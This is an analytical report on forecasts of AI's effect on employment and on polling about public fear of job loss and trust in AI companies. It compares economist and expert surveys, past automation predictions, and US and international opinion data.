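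Karger and colleagues attribute to AI a little over half of the fall in labor force participation by 2050 under rapid progress, or about ten million jobs. Spread evenly over 24 years, that is about 35,000 jobs a month, a far slower pace than some AI leaders describe.

The 2030 participation figures probably understate the effect economists think powerful AI would have, because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030 but the participation forecasts are for the beginning of that year. Someone who expected the decisive advances in mid-2030 would have had no reason to forecast any effect from them by January.

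Economists were relatively optimistic about office work. They expected business and analytical occupations to grow from 20.4% of the labour force in 2025 to 21% in 2030, and to stay at about that share until 2050 even under rapid AI progress. In that scenario, AI experts expected 18% by 2050 and superforecasters 16%.

Economists expected bigger changes in how income is divided. Under rapid AI progress, they forecast that workers' share of income would fall from 55% to 45% by 2050. They still expected the median household's income to reach $100,000 after inflation, compared with about $93,000 in their overall forecast.

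The sample is a weakness, since only 147 (3%) of the almost 4,900 experts Karger and colleagues invited finished the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel prize winners. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though adjusting for experience and location made little difference to the results. Participants also saw charts of past data while they answered, which may have pulled their forecasts towards familiar values.

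### Where the experts disagree

Economists differ more about what AI would do to the economy than about how good it will get. Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in economists' forecasts of unemployment in 2030. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 15% from economists expecting different unemployment rates at the same level of AI progress, and only 0.2% from disagreement about how fast AI would progress. For labor force participation in 2050, different expectations at the same level of AI progress accounted for 40% of the variation, and disagreement about the speed of progress for 0.2%.

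This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly disagree about AI itself. But the result depends partly on how little effect the participants expected. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 7% chance and another gives it 20%. If both expect unemployment of 6% under rapid progress and 5% otherwise, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. If both expected 20% unemployment under rapid progress, their forecasts would differ by about two points. The arrival date of powerful AI therefore matters a great deal to the forecasts of anyone who believes it would cause mass unemployment.

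A separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, but forecast nearly the same participation rate in that scenario (59.7% in 2030, compared with 59.3%). This suggests that economists can come to expect faster AI progress without becoming much more worried about employment. However, the panels contained different people, so the results don't prove that anyone changed their mind.

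In their written explanations, economists often said that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips. Many expected AI to replace workers at first and new kinds of work to make up for the lost jobs later. Others expected people whose skills had become obsolete to stop looking for work.

### Do institutions set the pace?

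In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the transformation will be slow, because its pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. The three contrast their view with "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. They attribute that belief to many AI chief executives and to some of the industry's strongest critics.

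In the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, similarly argues that organizations can be slow to adopt new technology. Many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have gone digital, and companies neglected videoconferencing until the pandemic. But companies switched to videoconferencing within weeks once they had to, and a recession could put similar pressure on employers to use AI.

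Others in the article expect faster change. Erik Brynjolfsson, who worked on the Canaries study of young workers, said he didn't think AI would take decades to raise productivity, as technology sometimes does. The investor Vinod Khosla predicted in 2025 that AI would replace 80% of jobs by 2030. That would be about 130 million American jobs, or 2.7 million a month from now through 2030.

The best recent evidence on the speed of AI progress comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. After studying Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI helping with the research. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed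 the tests, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

If the doubled pace lasted until the end of 2030, models would be as good by then as they would have been in early 2035 at the old pace. At 1.4 times the old pace, the equivalent date would be the second half of 2032. Economists who thought the rapid scenario unlikely therefore have some reason to consider it more likely.

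The evidence has large gaps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz nevertheless takes the findings to mean that AI could be improving itself without much human help in less than a year. He calls this a naive extrapolation and accepts that the estimates could be wrong.

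METR mostly measured tasks with clear right answers. Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI has improved rapidly on such tasks, but they see a growing gap between its performance there and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Much office work is also open-ended, such as deciding which of a client's problems matters most.

Faster AI progress doesn't necessarily make employers reorganise faster. If an insurer needs three years to rebuild its claims department around a capable model, getting that model in 2028 instead of 2030 makes the job losses start two years earlier but doesn't make them happen faster. Job losses across the economy would speed up if faster progress let AI take over many occupations at once, leaving displaced workers with fewer jobs to move to. New companies could also avoid the delay of reorganising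 by starting with few staff and taking customers from slower rivals.

So far, the evidence fits Kapoor and colleagues' view better than Khosla's. AI tools have improved greatly since 2024, but US unemployment is 4.0% and most executives report no effect on headcount. However, agents that can do long office tasks are recent, so employers have had little time to respond to them.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

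In 1978 the BBC programme *Horizon* warned that microprocessors would eliminate millions of jobs and asked whether Britain must accept "widespread unemployment". British unemployment then roughly doubled, to nearly 12% in 1984. Economists usually attribute the rise to a deep recession and the decline of heavy industry, so the forecast correctly predicted high unemployment but was probably wrong about its main cause.

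The best-known modern estimate comes from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who wrote in *The Future of Employment* (2013) that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations, then used an algorithm to extend those judgements to 702 occupations.

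Since then, US employment has grown by about 20 million, and unemployment has fallen from over 7% to 4.0%. This doesn't strictly refute Frey and Osborne, because they said they weren't estimating how many jobs would disappear, and the second decade of their time frame runs until 2033. But many readers took the 47% as a forecast of job losses, and that forecast has been wrong so far.

The estimate also depended on the method. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the US share at 9% after looking at the tasks individual workers did instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike. Karger and colleagues still describe Frey and Osborne's framework as the standard baseline for classifying which occupations computers could automate.

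It is too early to judge Amodei's May 2025 forecast. The early end of his range, one year, passed in May 2026 without a rise in unemployment. For the rate to reach 10% by May 2030, the number of unemployed Americans would have to grow by about 250,000 a month from now on. He also said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, which is harder to check because there is no agreed count of those jobs. The closest measure may be the Canaries study's figure for employment among young workers in exposed occupations, which has fallen by far less than half.

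Mustafa Suleyman forecast that AI would automate most professional office tasks by August 2027. Epoch AI's tests suggest that AI is still far from doing so.

### What a testable forecast needs

A forecast is testable if people who disagree about it today would later agree on whether it came true. It needs a published statistic, a place, a threshold and a deadline. Amodei's unemployment forecast has most of these, but he said only what AI "could" do, so almost no outcome can prove it wrong. He could fix that by giving a probability, such as a 30% chance that the official US unemployment rate will average at least 10% over some 12-month period before June 2030.

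Forecasts given as probabilities can also be scored. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one forecaster gives 10% unemployment a 50% chance and another gives it 5%. The first scores 0.25 whether or not it happens, while the second scores 0.0025 if it doesn't and about 0.90 if it does. One event is weak evidence of who forecasts better, so it helps to make many forecasts with earlier deadlines, such as how many junior office jobs there will be at the end of 2027.

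Forecasters must also specify how to identify AI's contribution, as the British example shows. A financial crisis could push unemployment to 10% by 2030 even if AI had no effect. One solution is to forecast a difference, for example that employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations will fall at least 10% behind the average. Another is to forecast unemployment with and without rapid AI progress, as Karger and colleagues did. But people can check a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. The economists estimated an 86% chance that rapid progress won't happen by 2030, and in that case nobody will be able to check their forecast for it.

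Kapoor and colleagues' view has a similar problem because they give no dates or numbers for jobs. If unemployment stays low, they can credit slow institutions, and if it rises, they can say the institutions changed faster than expected. They could make the view testable by estimating how many years will pass between AI matching people at a particular kind of office work and employment in that work falling by, say, a quarter.

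## What do people think of AI companies, and how worried are they about jobs?

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and that share has grown over the past year or two. Few trust AI companies to decide how the technology develops, though most people have no opinion of some of these companies. Workers worry much less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. Outside the rich English-speaking countries, people tend to trust AI more, but in some places people are also more likely to think it could take their jobs.

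Headlines often mix up people's views of AI, their views of AI companies and their expectations about jobs. Someone can like ChatGPT, distrust OpenAI and expect to keep her job.

### Expectations about jobs

Four American polls from 2026 cover most of what is known. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the polling firm's latest survey with Bentley University. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is based on phone interviews with 1,397 adults in March, 800 of them employed. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) describes a June poll of 4,531 adults by the firm Ipsos.

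| Poll | What people expect or fear | Latest result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, reported by McClain and Park | Fewer US jobs over the next 20 years | 71% | 64% in 2024 |
| Gallup | Fewer US jobs over the next ten years | 79% | 73% in 2025 |
| Quinnipiac University | Fewer job opportunities for people | 70% | 56% in April 2025 |
| Reuters | Someone in the household, including themselves, could lose work | 53% | – |
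| Quinnipiac University, employed people only | AI may make their own job obsolete | 30% | 21% in April 2025 |

None of these polls asked about mass unemployment. They measure how many people expect AI to reduce jobs, but provide little information about how large a loss those people expect. Someone who thinks AI will eliminate one job in a thousand and someone who thinks it will eliminate half should both answer "fewer jobs". Even the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, who mostly expect little extra unemployment, could give that answer, because they expect a smaller share of adults to work.

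More people expected job losses over ten years in Gallup's poll than over 20 years in Pew's. The difference is probably because Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 14% did. Among Pew's respondents who gave a view, 83% expected fewer jobs, which is close to Gallup's figure.

People can be right both that AI will reduce job opportunities and that their own job is safe, though some of the gap between the 70% who expect fewer opportunities and the 30% who are concerned about their own job may be wishful thinking. If AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs, everyone who expected fewer jobs would be right, and nine in ten workers would still keep theirs. Thirty percent of everyone now employed is about 49 million workers, more than 300 times the number of job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first 11 months of 2026. Only 10% of workers were "very" concerned.

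The household figure of 53% fits with this better than it seems to. If 30% of workers are concerned about their jobs, a household with two workers whose worries are unrelated has a 51% chance of including at least one who is concerned. This can't be the whole explanation, because couples share their worries and many households have one worker or none. People may also fear more for a partner, or for a child who has just left college, than for themselves.

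White-collar workers are no more pessimistic than blue-collar workers, although the best-known warnings are about office jobs. Quinnipiac University found that 71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar workers expected fewer opportunities. The gap between Democrats and Republicans varies by poll. Ipsos found that 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about a job in their household, a 14-point gap. On Quinnipiac's broader question about concern over AI, the gap was 11 points.

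Young people's expectations have worsened fastest. The share of under-30s who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years in Pew's surveys, and from 62% to 75% in one year in Gallup's. The share who told Gallup that AI would add jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

Polls disagree about whether the young are now more pessimistic than their elders. Quinnipiac found that 81% of Gen Z (born from 1997 to 2008) expected fewer opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. CBS News and YouGov found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. Pew found that 72–74% of people in every age group under 65 were pessimistic, compared with 63% of older people. Pew's survey is probably the better guide, because it is two and a half times the size of Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac's Gen Z result may come from fewer than 300 people, which would give it a margin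 of error of about seven points.

People can expect AI to make the country richer and still expect it to eliminate jobs. CivicScience, a polling firm, surveyed more than 7,300 adults online in October 2026 for a new index of attitudes to AI. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that positive answers on whether AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered negative ones by 10 points, while negative answers on whether it would create more jobs outnumbered positive ones by 30.4 points. These views are consistent with each other and close to the results of the economic models described earlier, in which output rises and workers' share of it shrinks.

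### Views of AI itself

Americans became much warier of AI between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out. According to McClain and Park, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It was still 52% in 2026, although expectations about jobs had got worse, which is one reason to treat the two separately.

Average concern stayed flat, but concern among adults under 30 rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 56% to 47%. On other questions, the population as a whole has recently become more negative about AI. The share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, though it had been 40% in 2023. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

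These trends are compatible because the questions measure different things. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 can't show any further worry on Pew's scale, but she can still change her mind about whether the harm outweighs the good.

People doubt AI mainly for reasons other than its ability. In a large survey that Anthropic commissioned, 75% of Americans rated AI at least as good as people at research, but nearly half wanted no AI involvement in that part of their own work.

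### Trust in AI companies

That survey is also the largest on trust in AI companies. Anthropic (2026) had YouGov question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. It found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed. The share was 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

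Anthropic's poll about its own industry deserves suspicion, even though the result is unflattering. Public distrust of the industry still helps Anthropic, which argues for mandatory safety testing and presents itself as more careful than its rivals. The survey also found that job loss was the most common fear in every state, at 64% nationally.

The ranking reversed when Morning Consult, a polling and data firm, asked 1,048 adults in May 2026 whom they trusted to use AI responsibly (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). Each institution's score is the share who said it could be trusted minus the share who said it couldn't. AI companies scored −14, large technology companies −18, news organisations and state and local government both −22, and the federal government −28.

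Who should make decisions about AI is partly a question about power, and people have reasons not to give private companies that power even if they think the companies are competent. Who would use AI responsibly is closer to a question about competence. Neither result shows that Americans generally trust AI companies more or less than their government.

Adults in households earning $100,000 or more gave AI companies a net score of +11, while those in households earning under $50,000 gave them −22.

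Morning Consult gets a third result by asking every day whether people trust particular companies and products "to do the right thing". Average net trust in ten leading AI brands was +8.5 in April 2026, meaning more people trusted them than distrusted them. That was down from a peak of about +12 in October 2025. Laughlin notes that the fall coincided with news of AI layoffs, deepfakes and mental-health incidents involving chatbots, but the timing alone can't show which of these, if any, contributed.

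The brand scores also show that many people know little about these companies. On average, 58% had no opinion of a given AI brand. For Anthropic it was 73%, with 17% trusting the company and 9% distrusting it. More people had an opinion of OpenAI, with 32% trusting it, 23% distrusting it and 44% unsure. Among people who know a brand, AI is the tenth most distrusted of the 198 types of product that Morning Consult tracks, between hard seltzer (a canned alcoholic drink) and social media. The differences near the top are small. Average distrust is 25.5% for AI brands and 32.2% for tobacco.

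The most favorable result for any AI company comes from the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of the reputations of the most visible companies in America. Axios (2026) reports that Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th. The public doesn't appear to view all AI companies the same way, and Anthropic ranked higher even though its CEO made the most famous prediction of mass white-collar job losses.

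OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with one point higher in 2024. For Anthropic, the gap between the parties was one point. Earlier in the year, Anthropic angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which may have won it support from Democrats. Rankings of this kind usually include ratings only from people who know the company. If this one did, Anthropic's high place reflects the opinion of a minority who may work in technology or use its products.

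Young adults in one poll were much harsher on the companies' leaders. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs*, describes a survey for CNBC of more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, run by Generation Lab, which also ran the youth poll on AI job losses described earlier. Respondents were asked whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI, and a majority distrusted each of the nine executives named. The most distrusted was Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells data software to governments, at 81%. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the least distrusted, at 65%, and Sam Altman was at 69%. According to Euronews (2026), about 75% distrusted Dario Amodei.

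The 75% distrust of Amodei is hard to reconcile with his company's 15th place. Age explains part of the gap, since Gen Z trusts AI brands less than any other generation in Morning Consult's data. But the format of the CEO poll probably matters more. Nadella's 65% distrust and 35% trust add up to 100%, so the poll seems to have had no "don't know" option. A 25-year-old who had never heard of Amodei would have had to choose, and could sensibly have chosen "don't trust".

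Morning Consult's survey let people skip the question, and its figures are much lower. Given a list of statements about AI companies, 12% agreed that their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run them. At least 60% chose neither. *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), which YouGov asked Americans on 13 November, names no leaders, so people may answer with one notorious executive in mind.

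Gallup asks Americans how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly, a question that mostly concerns employers, shops and banks. In 2026, 27% answered "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among people aged 18 to 29, trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Young people are the most exposed to any loss of entry-level jobs, and they have become less trusting of the firms that might hire them as well as the firms that make AI.

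Three in five Britons have a negative opinion of AI companies, according to Hale (2026), *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. But YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular.

### Do people who use AI worry less?

In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who use AI at work every day worry about job losses, compared with 70% of people who don't use it at all. Daily users may worry less because they see the software's mistakes, or because they learn to use it in ways that make them more valuable. It may also be that people who were already optimistic about technology took it up first. The survey's heaviest users, who use AI daily both at work and at home, are more likely than other Americans to be young, male, urban and college-educated, and nearly two-thirds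 of them say they try new technology early.

Even among people who use AI daily at work, a majority is worried. Other evidence also doesn't fit the idea that familiarity reassures people. In the same survey, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job loss than people with a high school education or less. Graduates also use AI more: 50% told Ipsos that they use it regularly, compared with 34% of people without degrees. If using AI reassured people as much as the 16-point gap suggests, graduates should be less worried, unless something else more than offsets the effect. Their jobs may do so, because AI exposure is highest in office and professional work.

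Quinnipiac found that half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were "very concerned" about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The question was about AI in general, and the first group was only 14% of the sample, or about 200 people.

Public opinion of AI got worse in the year before Quinnipiac's March poll, even though the share of Americans who had used it to research something rose from 37% to 51%. If using AI reassured people, the average view should have improved.

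### How the question changes the answer

Four polls between March and June 2026 asked Americans whether AI concerned or worried them. YouGov (2026) gave people a list of words and asked them to select all that described their feelings about advances in AI. The most common choice was "cautious", at 54%.

| Poll | How it asked | Share concerned or worried |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 31 March to 2 April | Tick any word on a list that applies | 47% |
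| Pew, reported by McClain and Park, June | Choose more concerned, more excited, or both equally | 52% |
| Reuters, June | Whether worried about the increased use of AI | 73% |
| Quinnipiac University, 19 to 23 March | Rate concern from "very" to "not at all" | 80% |

The lowest and highest figures come from polls taken about a week apart, too close together for a change in opinion to explain the 33-point gap. When given a list, people tick the few words that fit best, even if others also apply. Someone who ticks "cautious" may skip "concerned" but would probably answer "somewhat" if asked directly how concerned she is. Pew's figure would rise to 89% if it included the 37% who were equally concerned and excited.

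The same effect makes job fears look larger or smaller. In Morning Consult's survey, only 38% agreed that AI companies' products threaten people's jobs, but that was just one point behind misinformation, the most common of the 16 criticisms listed. The threat to jobs ranks near the top of both this list and Anthropic's, although the percentages are 26 points apart. Comparing rankings within a poll is usually more reliable than comparing percentages across polls.

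Pollsters also have to decide how much worry counts as being worried. Anthropic asked people to flag any of 20 possible harms that concerned them, then to rate each on a five-point scale, and it counted everyone above the bottom point. Its 64% therefore includes people who are only "somewhat worried" about job losses. Quinnipiac's question about workers' own jobs shows how much such choices matter, because it published every answer:

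- 10% were very concerned.
- 20% were somewhat concerned.
- 21% were not so concerned.
- 48% were not concerned at all.

It would be accurate to report either that 10% of workers are very concerned about losing their jobs to AI or that 30% are concerned. Counting everyone who chose an answer above the lowest would give 51%, but that includes people who said they were "not so concerned", a weaker phrase than Anthropic's "somewhat worried".

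Anthropic's figures for hopes and fears can't be compared with each other, because people could choose only three hopes from a list of 17 but could flag as many fears as they liked. With that limit, the average hope could score no more than 18%. So although 48% named curing diseases as a hope and 64% worried about job losses, this doesn't show that fear outweighs hope.

Survey results on trust in AI itself vary for similar reasons. A December 2025 YouGov survey found that 41% of Americans distrusted AI. Two months later, in a poll YouGov (2026) ran with The Economist, 58% trusted it "not much" or not at all. Morning Consult reported in its headline that nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI, but that figure combined the 36% who did not trust it at all with the 27% who trusted it "a little".

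Poll results depend partly on how pollsters find respondents. Quinnipiac dials phone numbers at random. YouGov recruits volunteers for its online panel and weights their answers so that the sample matches the population in age, sex, education and race. Verian, a British pollster, invites people at addresses drawn from the Royal Mail's database, a method that its *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) calls relatively expensive. Weighting can't correct for every difference. People who join online panels may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, and the panels leave out people without internet access.

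A large sample doesn't correct for bias in who joins an online panel. Anthropic's survey has a margin of error of only 0.6 points, compared with 3.3 for Quinnipiac's, but that margin covers only random variation in who is drawn from the panel. The bias may be small in practice. In YouGov's February poll, 63% of Americans had used AI, while only 27% of those Quinnipiac reached by phone volunteered that they never had. This suggests that use was higher among the phone respondents, the opposite of what we would expect if online panels were full of AI enthusiasts, though the two polls asked about use in different ways.

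A survey's sponsor can influence the results through the choice of questions. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 21 countries for Google and reported that people were excited about many uses of AI and preferred advancing AI over protecting the industries it affects. Someone who doesn't want to protect an industry may still want to protect its workers.

### Other countries

The United States and Britain are among the countries where people are most negative about AI. The table combines a late-2025 poll by Edelman (2025), a public relations firm, with Morning Consult's spring 2026 figures for trust in ChatGPT. The last column covers adults who use the internet and comes from a June 2026 report by S&P Global (2026), a financial data company.

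| Country | Embrace growing use of AI | Reject it | Net trust in ChatGPT | Think AI might replace their job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17% | 49% | +18.0 | About half |
| Britain | 18% | 46% | +11.2 | – |
| Germany | 16% | 42% | +21.8 | – |
| Brazil | 35% | 24% | +55.5 | – |
| China | 54% | 10% | – | About half |
| South Korea | – | – | +47.1 | Two-thirds |
| India | – | – | +72.5 | Two-thirds |

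Trust in ChatGPT was highest in Nigeria (+80.4) and lowest in Canada (+3.0). The United States ranked 21st of 28 countries. Trust rose over the year in most of the countries where Laughlin gives a trend, but fell in the United States, Canada and Australia. In Japan, trust grew along with use. The technology is much the same everywhere, so American distrust is not an inevitable response to it.

Worldwide opinion is more balanced than American opinion. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that nearly equal numbers of people say AI makes them excited and nervous, often the same people, and that this has changed little since 2023. In its 2025 data, the research institute Stanford HAI (2026) found that the share who think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks had risen from 55% to 59% in a year. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust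 in technology companies in general was down three points worldwide in Edelman's annual survey going into 2026, though it rose in China.

Europeans are about as pessimistic as Americans about jobs. In a Verian survey for the European Commission, cited by Euronews, 66% thought AI would destroy more jobs than it creates, while half thought it could help with problems such as disease and climate change. A 2025 study by the consultancy EY found that 42% of European employees worried about their own jobs. In Britain, a King's College London survey of 2,000 people in spring 2026 also found widespread fear about jobs in general and somewhat less about people's own. In the same survey, 41% had a negative view of AI and many were undecided.

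Some of the gap between rich and poorer countries may come from who answers the surveys. An online poll in India or Nigeria mostly reaches people who are richer, more urban and better educated than the average person there. In the United States, the same kinds of people trust AI brands most. Net trust is 23.7 among Americans earning $100,000 or more and 7.8 among those earning under $50,000. It is 17.9 in cities and 6.8 in rural areas. These differences are much smaller than the 54-point gap between India and the United States, so the sample probably explains only part of that gap.

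Distrust of AI isn't always higher in countries where more people fear for their jobs. Two-thirds of internet users in India think AI might replace their job, compared with about half in the United States, yet they trust ChatGPT far more than Americans do. The share in China is also about half, but most Chinese people embrace AI, while half of Americans reject it.

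## Does fear of job loss cause distrust of AI companies?

There is little evidence that expecting AI to eliminate jobs causes people to distrust the companies that build it, although it gives them an obvious reason to. In experiments, messages about job losses have changed how people feel about democracy, taxes and using AI at work, but none of those experiments measured trust in AI companies. The surveys that come closest to doing so suggest that general trust in institutions matters more than fear for one's own job.

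### How the two could be connected

Fear of job loss could cause distrust. An accountant who thinks OpenAI's products will eliminate her job may conclude that the company doesn't care what happens to people like her. Distrust could also make people more likely to expect job losses, because someone who thinks technology companies care only about profit will doubt their promises of new jobs. Or a third attitude could cause both. A person who dislikes big business may distrust AI companies and also expect employers to replace staff whenever they can.

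A third attitude, such as distrust of big business, can create a correlation between expecting job cuts and distrusting AI companies even if neither opinion affects the other. Suppose 40% of people distrust big business. Of these, 80% distrust AI companies and 80% expect AI to cut jobs. Among everyone else, 40% distrust AI companies and 50% expect job cuts. Within each group, the two opinions are unrelated. A pollster would still find that 61% of the people who expect job cuts distrust AI companies, compared with 48% of the people who don't.

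To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to change one attitude and measure the effect on the other. They could tell a random half of a sample about likely job losses, then ask everyone how much they trust AI companies. To test the reverse, they could tell half the sample about a scandal unrelated to jobs, such as a privacy breach at an AI company, then ask everyone what they expect to happen to jobs. If dislike of big business explains both attitudes, the link between them should disappear among people who feel the same way about big business. More than one explanation could be true, and fear and distrust could increase each other.

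### What surveys show

CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 Americans in May 2026 why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to gain power and replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine or make everyday tasks easier, so some people must have believed the companies had both good and bad motives.

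Many Americans, then, think AI companies are aiming for job losses, which makes it more plausible that fear of job loss leads to distrust. But people can believe that a company wants to replace workers without distrusting it, as a shareholder who approves of that aim might.

The same poll found that two-thirds of Americans doubt that government policy will make sure AI is used appropriately, and that those who doubt it are especially likely to expect job losses. All three explanations could produce this pattern. People who fear job losses may want protection they don't expect to get. People with little faith in government may expect nobody to prevent the losses. Or pessimists may give gloomy answers to both questions.

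Trust and job expectations have worsened together among young Americans. But Gallup found that they had also become more sceptical of AI's overall impact, so worry about jobs may be only one part of a more negative view of AI in general.

Other results cast doubt on the idea that job fear is the main source of distrust. In Anthropic's survey, the most educated people worried more about job losses than the least educated, yet in Morning Consult's, high earners trusted AI companies far more than low earners. Highly educated people and high earners overlap a great deal, so the people most worried about jobs seem to include many of those who trust the companies most. But the surveys used different questions and samples, and well-off people may have other reasons for trust that outweigh their worries.

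Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Beyond the machine*, tested the link more directly in Britain and Japan. In November 2024 they asked 3,235 people to rate their trust in AI from 1 to 7, and asked those with jobs how strongly they agreed that AI would replace their job entirely. In Britain the two answers were unrelated after the researchers allowed for people's other attitudes. In Japan, workers who expected to be replaced trusted AI slightly more, with a gap of about 0.4 points between those who completely disagreed and those who completely agreed.

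In both countries, trust in government, university scientists and other people predicted trust in AI. In Britain, other things being equal, people with the most trust in government scored about 0.7 points higher on trust in AI than people with the least. This supports the idea that people's general attitude to institutions shapes what they think of AI.

The study has important limits as evidence about AI companies. Pickering and colleagues asked only about AI, and someone who thinks AI is good enough to do her job may trust its answers but distrust the companies that make it. They also compared people who were equally scared of AI, which removes part of the effect of job fear if job fear reduces trust by making people scared. And they asked people about their own jobs, although far more people worry about jobs in general.

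Worry about AI and distrust of technology companies also seem to be separate attitudes. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, China and India. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want it regulated, but trust in technology firms made no significant difference to their support for regulation. Neither did occupation, which they take as a sign that concern about job losses is widely shared.

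*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a 2023 American survey that people who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions. Lundgren and Tallberg's result differs, perhaps because they asked whether AI requires regulation at all, and someone who trusts the companies can easily say yes. Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing AI development and banning some systems, which would hurt the companies directly.

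### What experiments show

Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, come closest to showing that fear of job loss damages trust, in this case trust in democracy. In a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries, those who thought AI replaced more work than it created were less satisfied with democracy, even after the researchers allowed for their politics, backgrounds and views of technology. In experiments in Britain and the United States, people who read about a future where AI replaces human labour reported less trust in democracy, and less willingness to get involved in political decisions about AI, than people who read about a future where it creates jobs.

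The experiments compared bad news with good news, so some of the difference may come from the good news raising trust. They also can't show why people reacted as they did. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, a press release about the study, acknowledges that the researchers did not examine the psychological mechanism. If people blame politicians for failing to control AI companies, they probably distrust the companies too. But they might instead blame politicians because they think the companies are doing what companies always do.

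In an experiment described in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022), a working paper from Bocconi University in Italy, Americans read a news-style article about a food manufacturer laying off 20% of its staff. One version gave no reason for the layoffs, and another said that machines would replace the workers. On average, learning about the machines didn't change people's support for helping the workers, for taxing or regulating firms, or for restricting trade and immigration.

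Ladreit treated support for taxing and regulating firms as a sign that people wanted to punish them. Readers who knew about the machines didn't want more punishment and were more likely to think the company's decision was justified. They became more worried about American jobs but not about their own. The experiment took place in August and September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and was about factory robots. Office workers might react differently to a story about software that does their work.

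People seem to react more strongly when the threat is personal. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked American workers how likely they were to lose their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was 35%. Golin and Rauh then gave some of the workers an estimate for their own occupation, which was higher than some workers' own answers and lower than others'. The estimates were the average answers of workers in an earlier survey, so the experiment tested the effect of beliefs, whether or not they were accurate.

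Workers whose estimate was 50 to 100 percentage points higher than their own guess wanted average income taxes to be four points higher and more than doubled the basic income they thought the government should pay. Bad news also made workers more likely to say they would join a union, which is a way to seek protection from an employer. Good news increased trust in politicians, so the closest measure of trust was again about government.

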